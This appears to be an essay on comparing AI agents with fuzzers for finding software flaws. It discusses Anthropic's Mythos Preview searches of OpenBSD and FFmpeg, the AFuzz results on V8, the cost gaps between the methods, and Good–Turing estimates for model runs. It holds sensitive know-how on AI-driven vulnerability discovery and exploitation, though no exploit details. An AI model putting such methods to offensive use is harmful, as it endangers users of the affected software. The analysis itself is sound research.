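### Flaws that survived years of fuzzing

When agents search heavily fuzzed software, most of the flaws that fuzzers find easily are already gone. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, of which a fuzzer can find 80 and an agent 50, including 40 that both can find. After years of fuzzing have removed the fuzzer's 80, the agent can find ten of the remaining 20 and the fuzzer none, although the fuzzer would have found more in the original program. Finding flaws that fuzzers missed shows that agents are useful alongside fuzzers, but it doesn't show which method would find more flaws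 in new software.

In the best-known example, Anthropic's search with Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues asked the model to rank a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then gave each agent a different file, starting with the most promising. Another agent filtered out trivial findings. The thousand runs on OpenBSD that found the 27-year-old flaw also produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost roughly $500.

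Several hundred agent runs on FFmpeg, a library for processing video, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. One of them had existed for 16 years, although FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs. It appears only when a frame contains tens of thousands of segments, while frames in ordinary videos contain a handful. A fuzzer can therefore execute the faulty code many times without triggering the flaw. Anthropic says that automated tests had reached one flawed line five million times without catching the problem.

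These costs include the failed runs, which makes them more useful than Big Sleep's single success. But Anthropic chose which searches to describe in detail, and others may have gone worse. It does report one large failure. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel found remotely triggerable flaws, but the model couldn't exploit any of them.

In a broader test, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in projects from OSS-Fuzz. The model caused 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels and took full control of the program's execution in ten targets. A crash isn't necessarily a new flaw, and with only one run per entry point, the test doesn't measure how much additional runs would help.

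Contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Anthropic says that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 found while testing the model. These outside checks show that many findings are real, but they don't compare the search with fuzzing.

Park and Yun compared their system, AFuzz, with the fuzzer Fuzzilli. AFuzz gives an agent an old V8 bug and asks it to find the same underlying mistake elsewhere in the code. Starting from about 750 old bugs, it found 40 bugs in roughly a month, including three duplicates. V8's developers have fixed 28, and four earned bounties totaling $35,000. Fuzzilli ran for 72 hours and found none.

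Google also fuzzes V8 continuously, which is stronger evidence that fuzzers struggle to find these bugs than the 72-hour run is. But fuzzers must be able to find some of them, because Google's own fuzzers had found one of the duplicates a day before AFuzz reported it.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison would give both methods the same target, money, time, starting knowledge and verifier. None of the studies above did this. The difference in spending is especially large. The table uses an assumed price of 4 cents per core-hour for fuzzing, and an estimate of the V8 spending based on AFuzz's cost of $19–28 per old bug in related tests.

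| Target | Spending on agents or combined systems | Fuzzing for comparison | Cost of that fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | Unknown | 150 core-hours | $6 |
| V8 | About $14,000–21,000 | 72 hours on up to 48 cores | Up to about $140 |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $359,000, including patching | 8,906 core-hours | $356 |

More fuzzing might not have changed the results much, because each additional flaw takes exponentially more machine time to find. But this should be tested, and comparing $140 of one method with thousands of dollars of the other doesn't test it.

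The ranking of two agent systems can reverse depending on whether they get the same number of old bugs or the same budget. With 100 old bugs each, AFuzz's four-stage version found nine flaws and a single-agent version found eight, but the four-stage version cost 2.4 times as much. With about $1,000 each, the single agent found eight flaws and the four-stage version found three.

Starting knowledge also affects the results. In three tests with a total budget of about $3,000, AFuzz found nine flaws when it started from old bugs. Without them, the agent found two for slightly more money. The numbers are small, but a comparison that gives old bugs to the agent and only ordinary seeds to the fuzzer probably measures some of this advantage. The comparison should also use the same verifier for both. A test that counts only crashes misses the logic errors that agents are good at finding, but one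 that also counts written reports has to include the cost of checking them.

Both methods also need repeated trials. Park and Yun took 21 flaws that AFuzz had found and reran the agent five times on the old bug that had led to each one. The best version found 15 of the 21 flaws again at least once and succeeded in 32 of the 105 attempts.

### Good–Turing for model runs

Fresh runs of a model with the same prompt on the same program are independent samples from a distribution, like the inputs of a black-box fuzzer. The Good–Turing estimate therefore applies to them too.

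Suppose an operator makes 100 such runs, and five flaws each turn up in exactly one of them. The estimated chance that the next run finds a new flaw is f₁/n = 5/100, or about 5%. If a run can find several flaws, 5/100 instead estimates the expected number of new flaws in the next run, which is at least as high as the chance of finding any.

The estimate also works when most runs find nothing. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) uses a version that counts only "interesting" results and estimates, for each source of samples, the chance that the next sample will give a new one. An operator could use this to choose between an agent and a fuzzer. If an agent run costs $20 and has an estimated 5% chance of finding a new flaw, each new flaw costs about $400. If 100 independent fuzzing campaigns cost $4 each and exactly one flaw appeared in only one campaign, the estimated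 chance for the next campaign is 1%, and each new flaw also costs about $400.

The estimate is rough because it rests on only five such flaws. A true chance anywhere from about 2% to 12% could easily produce the same count. The estimate also applies only to the next run. The chance falls as the agent finds more flaws, so the operator should expect fewer than five new ones over the next 100 runs.

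The operator also has to count the failed runs. If only 20 of the 100 runs found anything and a report includes only those 20, the estimate rises from 5% to 25%. A published list of successful findings is therefore not enough to calculate the estimate.

The estimate assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) sets out formally. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD didn't meet this condition, because each agent started with a different file. Suppose agents search each of a program's 1,000 files once and find 50 flaws, each in a different file. The estimate is again 5%, but every flaw has turned up only once because of how the operator divided the work. A 1,001st run would search a file again, and its chance of finding something new would depend on how much the first agent missed there. AFuzz's filter causes a similar problem, because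 it stops agents from repeating earlier ideas and so makes repeated findings rarer.

Mistakes in sorting the findings also distort the estimate. Two descriptions of one flaw may be counted as two flaws that each appeared once. False reports distort it more, because a model can produce a different one in each run. If the 28 false reports in Heelan's first test of o3 had all described different flaws, counting them as real would have put the estimate at 28% or more.

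The estimate can also be far too low when runs use each other's results, as it can for a coverage-guided fuzzer. A new model, prompt or set of tools changes the distribution, so the 5% can't be used to predict what a different agent would find in the same program.
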